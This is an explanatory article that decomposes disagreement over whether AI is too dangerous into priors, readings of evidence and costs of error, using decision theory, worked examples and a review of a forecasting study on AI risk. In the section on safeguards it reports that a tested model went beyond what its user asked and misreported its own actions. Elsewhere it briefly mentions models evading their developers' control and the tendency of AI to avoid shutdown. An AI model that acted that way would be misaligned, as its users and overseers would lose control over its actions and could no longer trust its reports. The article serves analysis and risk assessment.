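# Where disagreement about AI danger lies: prior probabilities, the reading of evidence, or the costs of error

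## What goes into a verdict that AI is too dangerous?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write software, hold conversations and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and their developers are working on more capable ones. Some researchers, politicians and members of the public think that the technology, or a particular product of it, is too dangerous to go ahead with, while others who have read much the same documents disagree.

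Anyone who concludes that AI is too dangerous has judged, knowingly or not, how likely harm was before looking at the evidence, how far the evidence should move that estimate, and how bad it would be to err in either direction. Two people can disagree on any of these judgments. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, connects them in a short formula. Doctors worked out a version of it in the 1970s for patients who might be ill.

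### One system, or the whole field

Two verdicts on AI came out on 3 September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which according to its *Safety overview* (2026) was the company's first model to reach "Critical", the higher of two danger levels, for hacking ability. The same day, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

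OpenAI judged the danger of a single system to decide whether to release it, while Sanders and Casar judged the danger of AI development as a whole, where the choice is whether to continue or restrict it. These verdicts don't contradict each other, since a person could think Astra is safe enough to sell and still want the pause because they think its successors won't be.

For a single system, danger usually means a specified amount of damage. OpenAI's rulebook for releases, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model that reaches the High level of capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. California's law on the most capable models, SB 53, sets a much lower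 threshold. Its definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). The definition also covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*).

Definitions alone can produce disagreement. Anterola and colleagues compared the hacking thresholds of three companies. OpenAI's depended on what a model could do, while Google DeepMind's depended on how much extra harm to expect from it. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had none. The same model could cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's, even if both companies agreed on every fact about it.

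Judging whether an AI system is too dangerous includes judging its safeguards. OpenAI tightened its internal controls while Astra was still in development because it could not rule out the Critical level. The model did turn out to be Critical, but OpenAI released it because, according to *Path to Astra*, the company believed its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough. In tests, a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, proved capable of going further than its user had asked and of misreporting its own actions, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed at the end of September that it would not release that model, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

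For AI development as a whole, the feared harm is larger and vaguer. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, define superintelligence partly by performance, as AI that matches or exceeds human beings across a broad range of tasks, and partly by danger, as AI able to plan and execute "the disempowerment of humanity". The fears behind the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures, range from economic obsolescence to human extinction. According to its preamble, AI tools may also bring "unprecedented health and prosperity". An overly broad restriction could delay these benefits.

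The evidence also differs. An evaluation (a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do) gives direct evidence about the system tested. Nobody can test the next twenty years of AI development this way, so evidence for the larger verdict has to be indirect.

### Probability, odds and evidence

Both kinds of verdict rest on a probability of danger. Danger is easiest to treat as a yes-or-no matter, where the system either would or wouldn't cause the harm in question. Real harm comes in degrees, and Anterola and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the number of attacks per year, the chance that each succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does. The yes-or-no version leaves out the amount of harm but keeps the structure of the decision.

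A person's prior is the probability they assign to danger before considering a specified piece of evidence. Once they have taken account of one test result, the revised probability becomes their prior for the next, so the division between prior and evidence depends on which piece of evidence one starts from. Whether the inputs to a verdict can be separated at all is open to dispute.

The arithmetic is simpler with odds, which are the probability of danger divided by the probability of no danger. A probability of 2% is odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. A probability of 50% is odds of 1. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a very short form, which appears in the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule*:

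$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{prior odds}$$

The posterior odds are the odds of danger after taking the evidence into account. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if there is danger, divided by its probability if there is none. A ratio of 8 multiplies the odds by eight, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, however alarming the evidence looks.

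We can't tell how much a test result should count until we know how often the test flags dangerous systems (its hit rate) and how often it flags acceptable ones (its false-alarm rate). Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, illustrates this with red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure against a new model lowers the odds of danger by a factor of nine. If more aggressive testers still succeed against 90% of dangerous models but also against 85% of acceptable ones, five independent failures lower the odds less than that single failure did. If they succeed against 90% of both, a failure provides no information about whether the model is dangerous. Yet red-teaming results are often reported as an attack success rate, which gives the hit rate but not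 the false-alarm rate.

Harmless test results are also weaker evidence of safety when the harm is rare. Kaur compares a dangerous model with an acceptable one that misbehaves half as often. If the dangerous model misbehaves once in 100 prompts, 520 harmless responses in a row cut the odds of danger by a factor of about 14. If it misbehaves once in 1,000, they cut the odds by only about 23%, which is barely evidence. Two people can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same results if they assume different rates of misbehaviour.

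### Two errors and the danger threshold

A verdict that AI is too dangerous depends on both the probability of danger and the losses from a wrong decision. A decision-maker can treat something dangerous as safe or something safe as dangerous, and the losses from these errors are rarely equal. If a needless restriction causes a loss of one unit and a missed danger causes a loss of R units, R is the cost ratio.

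Let p be the probability of danger. Releasing the system has an expected loss (the loss weighted by its probability) of pR. Holding it back has an expected loss of 1 − p, since the loss arises only if the system was safe. Holding back is the better choice when

$$pR > 1-p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{1}{R}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{1}{1+R}.$$

The last expression is the danger threshold, the probability of danger above which restriction has the lower expected loss. Kohn (2009) gets the same result for medicine in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*. If failing to treat a sick patient causes a loss of B and treating a healthy one causes a loss of C, treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above C/(B + C). With R = B/C, the two formulas are identical.

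If missing a real danger is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for judging AI too dangerous is a probability of 50%. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the threshold is about 1%, and someone who thinks human extinction is a million times as bad as a needless pause should want the pause at a probability of one in a million. A person can therefore consistently believe that AI is probably fine and that it should be stopped. The threshold can also be above 50%. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a paper on allocating donated kidneys, assumes in its main results that a miss is half as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of two thirds.

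Kaur applies the rule to AI releases and calculates how much evidence it requires. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a clean result strong enough to cut the odds of danger a hundredfold. If dangerous models misbehave once in 100 prompts and acceptable ones half as often, 915 harmless responses are enough. If dangerous models misbehave once in 10,000 prompts, and acceptable ones still half as often, the regulator needs 92,097.

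R also depends on what would happen otherwise. If a rival company is about to release an equally dangerous system, holding back one's own prevents less harm, so R is smaller. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI takes other companies' behaviour into account under the name "marginal risk". Two people who feel the same about deaths and delays could still disagree about R because they disagree about what the rival will do.

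### A worked example

Suppose a company is about to release a model, and everyone agrees on a prior of 2%. An evaluation flags 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. The company regards releasing a dangerous model as 20 times as bad as holding back a safe one. (The figures are invented.)

The danger threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. Before the evaluation, the probability of danger is 2%, so the verdict is "release". Then the evaluation flags the model. The likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 10%, or 8, which raises the odds of danger from 1 to 49 to 8 to 49. The probability of danger is now 8/57, or about 14%, so the verdict changes to "hold back".

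Counting models gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such models, 20 are dangerous, and the evaluation flags 16 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 safe ones. So 16 of the 114 flagged models, or 14%, are dangerous. Most flagged models are safe, which surprises people who see only the 80% hit rate. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Bayes’ rule* makes the same point about cancer tests, where a low prior can keep the probability modest even after fairly strong evidence. Holding back a flagged model is still right on these numbers, because releasing it has an expected loss of about 2.8 units and holding it back about 0.86.

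The table keeps the flag and changes one input at a time.

| Case | Prior | Likelihood ratio | Cost ratio | Probability after the flag | Danger threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 8 | 20 | 14.0% | 4.8% | Hold back |
| Lower prior | 0.5% | 8 | 20 | 3.9% | 4.8% | Release |
| Evaluation flags 40% of safe systems | 2% | 2 | 20 | 3.9% | 4.8% | Release |
| Lower cost ratio | 2% | 8 | 5 | 14.0% | 16.7% | Release |

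Together, the two formulas imply that holding back is the better choice when prior odds × likelihood ratio × cost ratio is greater than 1. In the original case the product is about 3.3, so the verdict flips if any one of the three inputs shrinks by more than that factor. This happens when the prior falls below about 0.6%, the likelihood ratio below about 2.4 (where the evaluation flags roughly a third of safe systems), or the cost ratio below about 6.1.

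A verdict depends only on the product of the inputs, so you can't tell from "release" alone which input led to it. Working out how much each input contributes to a disagreement between two people requires more than their verdicts.

The example also shows when an evaluation can't change the verdict. If the model had passed, the likelihood ratio would have been 20% divided by 90%, or about 0.22. A person with a prior above roughly 18% would hold the model back even then, and a person with a prior below 0.6% would release it even after a flag. The result matters only to someone whose prior falls between those figures. Two people on opposite sides of that range can both read the result correctly and keep their opposing verdicts. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out limits of this kind for doctors deciding whether to order a test. The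 range is narrower if the test itself has a downside.

### Why the source of a disagreement matters

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work on models over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It is hard for outsiders to tell why the two companies decided differently. They had different models, test results and safeguards, and they may have disagreed about how harmful delay would be. What would resolve such a disagreement depends on which of these differences caused it.

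A disagreement over evidence calls for tests. If one person thinks an evaluation flags 10% of safe systems and another thinks 40%, they can run it on systems already known to be safe and count how many it flags. According to Kaur, measuring the hit rate requires a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, which laboratories routinely build, though almost none report the rate they measure. The false-alarm rate is even harder to measure, because someone must first establish that a model really is acceptable.

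Counting flags cannot settle how many months of delayed medical research a given reduction in risk is worth. People who disagree about the costs of error have to argue or, failing that, bargain, and a bargain can change the options themselves. OpenAI announced that it planned to make Astra available while limiting access to its most advanced hacking abilities, which gives up some of the benefit to avoid much of the possible harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the two conditions for lifting the ban in the superintelligence statement as broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. The first concerns evidence, which research could supply, while the second depends partly on what people are willing to risk, and for what.

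Tests and arguments may not quickly resolve a disagreement over priors. In the worked example, a person who starts at one in 10,000 would hold the model back only after three independent evaluations of the same quality flagged it in a row. That is feasible for one model, but AI development as a whole has no such supply of independent tests, and people who disagree about the prior often disagree about which past cases are relevant to it. Enough evidence would eventually outweigh any difference in priors, and most differences in the costs of error, but people may have to make decisions about AI before then.

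Finding out which difference is behind a disagreement is itself a research problem. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view. An adversarial collaboration is a joint study by people who disagree but settle in advance what would count as evidence. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one with 22 participants, some general forecasters and some specialists, who disagreed about the risk that AI poses to humanity over the next century. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 to find out what drove the large disagreements between specialists and forecasters in an earlier forecasting tournament.

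## How can a difference between two verdicts be divided into three parts?

Holding an AI system back is the better choice when prior odds × likelihood ratio × cost ratio is greater than 1. It is awkward to divide a product among its factors, because the effect of changing one factor depends on the size of the others. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the cut-off of 1 becomes 0. That sum is the margin:

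$$\text{margin} = \ln(\text{prior odds}) + \ln(\text{likelihood ratio}) + \ln(\text{cost ratio})$$

A positive margin means "restrict", which for a single model means holding it back, and a negative margin means "release". The first term is the prior log-odds, which is 0 at a probability of 50% and negative below that.

### Two people and one model

Suppose an evaluation has flagged a model, and a pessimist and an optimist have to decide what to do with it. The pessimist has a prior of 10%, a likelihood ratio of 5 and a cost ratio of 100. The optimist's figures are 1%, 2 and 10. These numbers are made up, but real people's forecasts can be expressed in the same way.

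| | Pessimist | Optimist | Difference in logarithms | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 10% (−2.20) | 1% (−4.60) | 2.40 | 43% |
| Likelihood ratio | 5 (1.61) | 2 (0.69) | 0.92 | 16% |
| Cost ratio | 100 (4.61) | 10 (2.30) | 2.30 | 41% |
| Margin | 4.02 | −1.60 | 5.62 | 100% |

The pessimist holds the model back and the optimist releases it. Their margins are 5.62 apart, and since each margin is a sum, the gap is the sum of the differences between matching terms:

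$$5.62 = \ln\frac{1/9}{1/99} + \ln\frac{5}{2} + \ln\frac{100}{10} = \ln 11 + \ln 2.5 + \ln 10$$

The pessimist's prior odds are 11 times the optimist's, the likelihood ratio is 2.5 times as large, and the cost ratio is 10 times as large. The order in which we compare the inputs doesn't affect the shares, and neither does the base of the logarithms, because changing the base rescales all the differences equally.

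These shares describe the gap between the two people and don't explain either person's verdict. The pessimist's prior contributes −2.20 to the pessimist's own margin, because a 10% probability of danger favors releasing the model. The difference in priors is still the largest part of the disagreement, because the optimist's prior is so much lower.

A share can also be negative. If the optimist had read the flag as more alarming than the pessimist did, with a likelihood ratio of 8, the optimist would still have released the model (margin −0.21). The shares would then be 57% for the prior, −11% for the evidence and 54% for the costs. The disagreement about evidence is real and partly cancels the other two, but calling it "minus 11% of the disagreement" is not very helpful, so in such a case it is better to report the differences themselves.

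The evidence term is older than the rest of the formula. Alan Turing multiplied odds by likelihood ratios in his codebreaking work in 1941. *Weight of Evidence* (1985), by the statistician I. J. Good, uses its title as the name for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Adding this logarithm to the prior log-odds is Bayes' rule in logarithmic form. Good noted that the right action usually depends on utilities as well, which enter the margin through the cost ratio.

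Turing measured small weights of evidence in decibans. One deciban of evidence multiplies the odds by about 5/4, which Good thought was about the smallest difference in evidence that human judgment can perceive. The pessimist and the optimist are about four decibans apart on the evidence and a little over ten apart on the prior. If Good was right, the shares are only rough, because moving one person's likelihood ratio by one deciban, a change that person might not notice, can put the evidence share anywhere from 13% to 20%.

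There may still be a practical reason to ask people for logarithms. *The ultimate issue error in scientific inference* (2024) cites evidence that people combine information more easily as log ratios than as ratios or probabilities.

### Which differences could change a verdict

A verdict changes only when the margin crosses zero, so the largest share of the gap isn't always the most promising thing to argue about. The table starts from the optimist's inputs and replaces one or more of them with the pessimist's.

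| Inputs taken from the pessimist | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.60 | Release |
| Likelihood ratio | −0.68 | Release |
| Cost ratio | 0.70 | Hold back |
| Prior | 0.80 | Hold back |
| Likelihood ratio and cost ratio | 1.62 | Hold back |
| Prior and likelihood ratio | 1.71 | Hold back |
| Prior and cost ratio | 3.10 | Hold back |
| All three | 4.02 | Hold back |

The optimist's verdict would change if the optimist adopted either the pessimist's prior or the pessimist's cost ratio. Adopting only the pessimist's reading of the evidence would not change it, because the optimist is 1.60 short of holding the model back and their readings of the evidence differ by only 0.92.

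One good argument could win over the optimist, but the pessimist is harder to persuade. The pessimist's margin is 4.02 and no single difference is larger than 2.40, so the pessimist could accept the optimist's figure for any one input and still want to hold the model back. Accepting both the optimist's prior and the optimist's cost ratio would reduce the margin by 4.70, which is enough to change the pessimist's verdict.

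If they agreed on a likelihood ratio anywhere between 0.09 and 9.9, a range that includes both of their current estimates, their verdicts would still be opposed. New evidence could still bring them to the same verdict. If a second, independent evaluation flagged the model and both gave that result a likelihood ratio of 10, it would add 2.30 to each margin. The optimist's margin would rise to 0.70 and both would hold the model back, although the gap between their margins would still be 5.62.

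*A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (Shapley and Shubik, 1954) proposes a measure of how power is divided among the members of a legislature. Members join a coalition one at a time in random order, and a member's power is the probability that their arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. We can apply this measure to the three inputs by treating each input as a member. If we change the optimist's inputs to the pessimist's one at a time in random order, the verdict flips as soon as either the prior or the cost ratio changes. Each therefore has a power of one half, and the likelihood ratio has none. Changing the pessimist's inputs to the optimist's gives the same figures, although the verdict then flips only once both the prior and the cost ratio have changed.

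So evidence makes up 16% of the gap but has no power over the verdict. Power is sensitive to the inputs, however. If the optimist's cost ratio were 20 instead of 10, adopting any one of the pessimist's three inputs would change the optimist's verdict, though the likelihood ratio would only just be enough. Each input would then have a power of one third, while the evidence share of the gap would rise only from 16% to 19%. Reports of power should therefore include how close the margins are to zero.

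### The same gap measured in probabilities

People usually state the chance of danger as a probability, such as 2% or 36%, rather than in log-odds. After the flag, the pessimist's probability of danger is 35.7% and the optimist's is 2.0%, a gap of 33.7 percentage points. Comparing these probabilities leaves out the cost ratio, which accounts for 41% of the gap between the margins. The effects of the other two inputs, the prior and the reading of the evidence, can't be cleanly separated in this comparison either.

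| | Likelihood ratio 2 | Likelihood ratio 5 | Effect of the higher likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior 1% | 2.0% | 4.8% | 2.8 points |
| Prior 10% | 18.2% | 35.7% | 17.5 points |
| Effect of the higher prior | 16.2 points | 30.9 points | |

If we start with the optimist and change the prior first, the probability rises from 2.0% to 18.2%, and changing the likelihood ratio then raises it to 35.7%. In this order, evidence explains 17.5 of the 33.7 points, a little over half. If we change the likelihood ratio first, evidence explains only 2.8 points, or about 8%, and the prior explains the rest. Two analysts could therefore publish conflicting findings from the same numbers without either making an arithmetic error.

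This happens because a likelihood ratio multiplies the odds, and multiplying small odds adds very few percentage points. Good made a similar point against a philosopher who had proposed measuring support for a hypothesis by the change in its probability. Going from 1/2 to 3/4 and going from 3/4 to 1 are both rises of a quarter, but the second requires certainty, and a rise of a quarter from 0.9 is impossible.

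Social scientists had the same difficulty when comparing populations. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) traces two of the best-known methods. In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa asked how much of the difference between two groups' death rates came from their different age, sex and racial make-up, and how much from different death rates among people of the same age, sex and race. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, working separately, used regressions to divide wage gaps into a part due to workers' characteristics and a part due to how the labour market rewarded those characteristics.

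One of Kitagawa's two ways of handling the overlap was to report it separately as an interaction. If we start from the optimist's figures, switching to the pessimist's prior alone adds 16.2 points, switching to the pessimist's evidence alone adds 2.8, and another 14.7 appear only when both change. This leaves almost half the gap unassigned. The split also depends on whose figures we start from, because starting from the pessimist's gives 30.9 for the prior, 17.5 for the evidence and −14.7 for the interaction.

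Kitagawa's other method weighted each difference by the simple average of the two groups. The equivalent here is to average over the two orders, which attributes 23.6 points to the prior and 10.2 to the evidence, including half of the interaction in each.

### Shapley averaging and its price

With more than two inputs there are more orders to average over, and the general method comes from game theory. The Shapley value divides what a group of players earns together among its members, and Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, built a general framework on it for decomposing statistics such as measures of inequality. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, give the formula. If f is the outcome and there are n inputs, the contribution of input j is

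$$C_j=\sum_{s}\frac{k!\,(n-k-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(s\cup\{j\})-f(s)\bigr]$$

Here s runs over every set of inputs other than j, including the empty set, and k is the number of inputs in s. For the two people, f(s) is the probability when the inputs in s come from the pessimist and the rest come from the optimist. The brackets contain the effect of changing input j after the inputs in s have changed, and the fraction in front is the probability that exactly those inputs change before j if the order is random.

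According to Audoly and colleagues, the Shapley method is the only one with four properties. The contributions add up exactly to the total. The order of the inputs makes no difference. An input that never affects the outcome gets zero. If the outcome is a combination of several others, its contributions combine in the same way. When the outcome is a sum, as the margin is, the formula returns each term, so the 43%, 16% and 41% are also Shapley shares.

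However, the averages don't predict how far a successful argument would move either person. If they changed their minds about the evidence, the optimist's probability would rise by 2.8 points and the pessimist's would fall by 17.5. The 10.2-point figure is the average size of those two changes.

Averaging also doesn't settle which scale to use. We could skip the logarithms and divide up the difference between the two products, 55.6 for the pessimist and 0.2 for the optimist. The verdicts stay the same if the cut-off is 1 instead of 0. But Shapley averaging over the six possible orders then assigns 39% of the gap to the prior, 22% to the evidence and 39% to the costs. The four properties hold on either scale. The case for logarithms is that a tenfold difference counts the same wherever it starts, and that they make averaging unnecessary.

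The result can also depend on how finely someone divides the inputs. Suppose the flag came from two evaluations, with likelihood ratios of 2.5 and 2 for the pessimist and 2 and 1 for the optimist. The overall ratios are still 5 and 2, but treating the evaluations as separate inputs lowers the prior's contribution from 23.6 points to 23.4. The change is tiny, but it is odd because nobody's prior has changed. Guillermo Owen's variant of the method avoids this by keeping related inputs together as a block, and *Inequality decomposition values* recommends it for dividing income inequality among sources of income. Grouping also saves work, since three inputs require eight calculations and ten require 1,024. That difference is trivial for a formula this short, but running a large economic model for each calculation would be slow.

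### Several pieces of evidence

Real disputes about AI involve many test results, incidents and arguments. If these pieces of evidence are independent of one another, both among dangerous systems and among safe ones, their weights add, so each piece can have its own line in the table. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (2013), a paper on an early medical expert system, traces this additive property to the philosopher C. S. Peirce in 1878.

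Independence is often a poor assumption. Two evaluations may use similar prompts, or two reports may rely on the same incident. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) gives the general rule, in which each piece counts only for what it adds to the pieces before it:

$$\ln\frac{P(e_1,e_2\mid \text{danger})}{P(e_1,e_2\mid \text{no danger})}=\ln\frac{P(e_1\mid \text{danger})}{P(e_1\mid \text{no danger})}+\ln\frac{P(e_2\mid e_1,\text{danger})}{P(e_2\mid e_1,\text{no danger})}$$

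Two people can disagree about the evidence solely because they disagree about whether the tests are independent. Suppose three evaluations flag the model, and both people agree that the flags, taken individually, have likelihood ratios of 2, 2 and 1.25. The pessimist thinks the evaluations are independent and multiplies the ratios to get 5. The optimist thinks all three detect the same quirk, so once one of the stronger flags is counted, the others add nothing and the combined ratio is 2. The entire evidence gap of 0.92 comes from their views of how the tests relate to one another, so asking them how strong each result is on its own would not reveal it.

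Order matters again here, even with logarithms. If the optimist hears about the strong flag first, that flag gets the full weight of 0.69 and the weak flag gets nothing. If the weak flag comes first, it gets 0.22 and the strong one gets 0.47. The total is 0.69 either way, so the three-way split between prior, evidence and costs doesn't change as long as the evidence is treated as one block. To rank the individual pieces of evidence, the two people would have to agree on an order or average over orders. Good advised juries to split evidence into pieces but imagine hearing them in a different order, to check whether their judgments are consistent.

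More evidence doesn't necessarily bring the margins closer together, because a result that both people read alike moves both margins by the same amount. If their readings of five independent results each differed by 0.92, always in the same direction, the evidence would account for almost half the gap and the prior's share would fall to 26%.

*Evolution of forecast disagreement in a Bayesian learning model* (Lahiri and Sheng, 2008) similarly divides disagreement among expert forecasters into differences in their initial beliefs, in how much weight they gave those beliefs and in how they interpreted public information. Initial beliefs explained nearly all the disagreement 24 months before the outcome, but their share fell to 30% as the date approached. Lahiri and Sheng could estimate these shares because they had repeated forecasts of the same outcomes from several countries, whereas a single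 pair of verdicts on AI provides no comparable data.

### More than two options

A company can also limit a release, as OpenAI planned to do with Astra. Suppose that a limited release causes 10% of the full loss if the model is dangerous, and 30% of the loss from holding it back if the model is safe. With posterior odds q and cost ratio R, the expected losses, each divided by the probability that the model is safe, are:

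- qR for a full release
- 0.1qR + 0.3 for a limited release
- 1 for holding the model back.

A limited release is better than a full one when qR is above 1/3, and holding the model back is better than a limited release when qR is above 7. The margin is the logarithm of qR, so it now has two cut-offs, at −1.10 and 1.95. The optimist, at −1.60, still wants a full release, and the pessimist, at 4.02, still wants to hold the model back. The gap between them and its three shares haven't changed.

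With a compromise option, smaller changes of mind can alter a decision. Adopting the pessimist's likelihood ratio raises the optimist to −0.68, which now means a limited release, and adopting the pessimist's prior or cost ratio leads to the same choice. The pessimist will also accept a limited release after adopting the optimist's prior (1.62) or cost ratio (1.71). With only two options, no single concession could change the pessimist's decision, and adopting the pessimist's likelihood ratio did not change the optimist's.

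Suppose a limited release causes a fraction a of the loss from a missed danger and a fraction b of the loss from a needless delay. The limited release is the best choice for some range of margins only if a + b is less than 1. Otherwise, at every margin, either full release or delay is at least as good.

People may also disagree about a and b. Suppose the pessimist doubts the safeguards and thinks a limited release of a dangerous model would still cause half the full loss. The pessimist's upper cut-off then falls from 1.95 to 0.34, and adopting the optimist's prior no longer changes the pessimist's decision. The margin does not include this disagreement about safeguards. Each extra option adds two such loss figures, so a disagreement over three options has five possible sources instead of three.

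## What happened when sceptics and worried experts worked together for eight weeks?

Working out how much each cause contributes to a disagreement requires numerical estimates from both sides. The Forecasting Research Institute collected some in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how specialists and "superforecasters" (skilled generalist forecasters) estimated the probabilities of various threats to humanity, then discussed them for four months with incentives to share their best arguments. Neither group changed the other's forecasts much.

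The gap was widest on AI. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster's figures were 2.13% and 0.38%.

Some readers blamed the tournament's design. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months was too little time to discuss them alongside a dozen other questions. One participant had noticed nobody with much machine-learning expertise, and another had watched the team discussions fade. The institute therefore devoted its adversarial collaboration of April and May 2023 to AI alone, with fewer people and more of their time. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published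 a version in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The institute picked its sceptical group from the tournament. All 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had stood out for good reasoning and a collaborative manner. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, the institute sought 11 people likely to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

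The two groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Extinction would count, and so would a collapse that kept world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics had extra homework, including a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended three question sessions with AI risk experts. Rosenberg and colleagues don't describe giving the concerned group an equivalent introduction to the sceptics' arguments.

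Most of the debate took place on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls and intervened on the forum a few times when the tone turned combative.

Staff and participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into 33 "flash" questions, which took participants about ten minutes each, and four questions that took about an hour each. All but one concerned events by 2030. For every question, participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes and the probability of existential catastrophe if it was. The institute calculated what their probability of catastrophe would have to be if the answer was no.

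### How far the forecasts moved

| Group | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptical, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Measured in percentage points, the gap between the two groups' medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9, and almost all of the change came from the concerned group. Measured in log-odds, the gap shrank by only 8%, from 5.81 to 5.34, and nearly two fifths of the change came from the sceptics.

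The concerned group's median fell only because the participant in the middle went from 25% to 20%. This participant moved because influential people had taken the risk more seriously over the previous couple of months than the participant expected, which had little to do with the sceptics. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators and the public were starting to react. Two other participants in the group also cited the policy response; one went from 60% to 30% and the other from 21% to 18%.

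Three others in the group lowered their forecasts, and nobody raised theirs. One went from 65% to 55% after the forum discussions and flash questions persuaded them to put more weight on an AI takeover that leaves some humans alive. Another found the record of *Homo sapiens* wiping out other human species less bleak than expected, and the third gave no reason.

Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. Several of these changes came from doing the exercise rather than from the other side's arguments. One sceptic raised their forecast partly because they realised that a collapse this century would count even if extinction followed later. Another lowered theirs to match the results of separate calculations. A third raised theirs after a discussion of instrumental convergence (the idea that AI systems with very different aims would tend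 to seek resources and avoid shutdown), then lowered it by a larger amount because they expected regulation to slow the technology.

The most instructive change was also the smallest in percentage points. During a call, a sceptic who had started at 0.000001% estimated that there was about a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change that forecast, almost certainly upwards. Because a forecast you expect to raise later is already too low, the sceptic multiplied it by ten and eventually finished at 0.0001%, a hundred times the starting figure. In log-odds, that change was more than three times as large as the concerned group's biggest move, from 60% to 30%.

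All 22 people took part in the discussions, so there is no comparison group that only followed the news for those two months. The only evidence of why they changed their views is the reasons they gave, which suggest that the debate accounts for little of the change in the concerned group.

### Did they understand each other?

At the end, the institute asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists matched well. Sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. Concerned participants listed the same points for them. Sceptics also correctly listed the concerned group's arguments, which were fast progress, the technical difficulty of controlling AI, and commercial pressure to be careless.

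A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary pointed out that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's list left out the first argument on the original, that survival requires many things to go right. The omission is odd because this argument is close to a mirror image of the sceptics' own leading argument.

Seven sceptics and six concerned participants said they were satisfied or very satisfied with the other group. Some still complained that their opponents misunderstood them, and the institute did not ask during the project whether people felt understood. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the findings as evidence against misunderstanding as the cause of the dispute, calling it "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because being able to list an argument is a fairly weak test of understanding, and they acknowledge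 that deeper understanding might take longer.

Another commenter drew a harsher lesson from the summary, writing that a long argument that fails to move intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough, especially as superforecasters had little to lose by admitting to a risk of 2% or 3%. This would be a strong point if their records covered this kind of question, but most evidence of forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. In one large competition, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Nobody knows how much of that skill carries over to questions with a deadline of 2100.

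### Measuring how good a crux is

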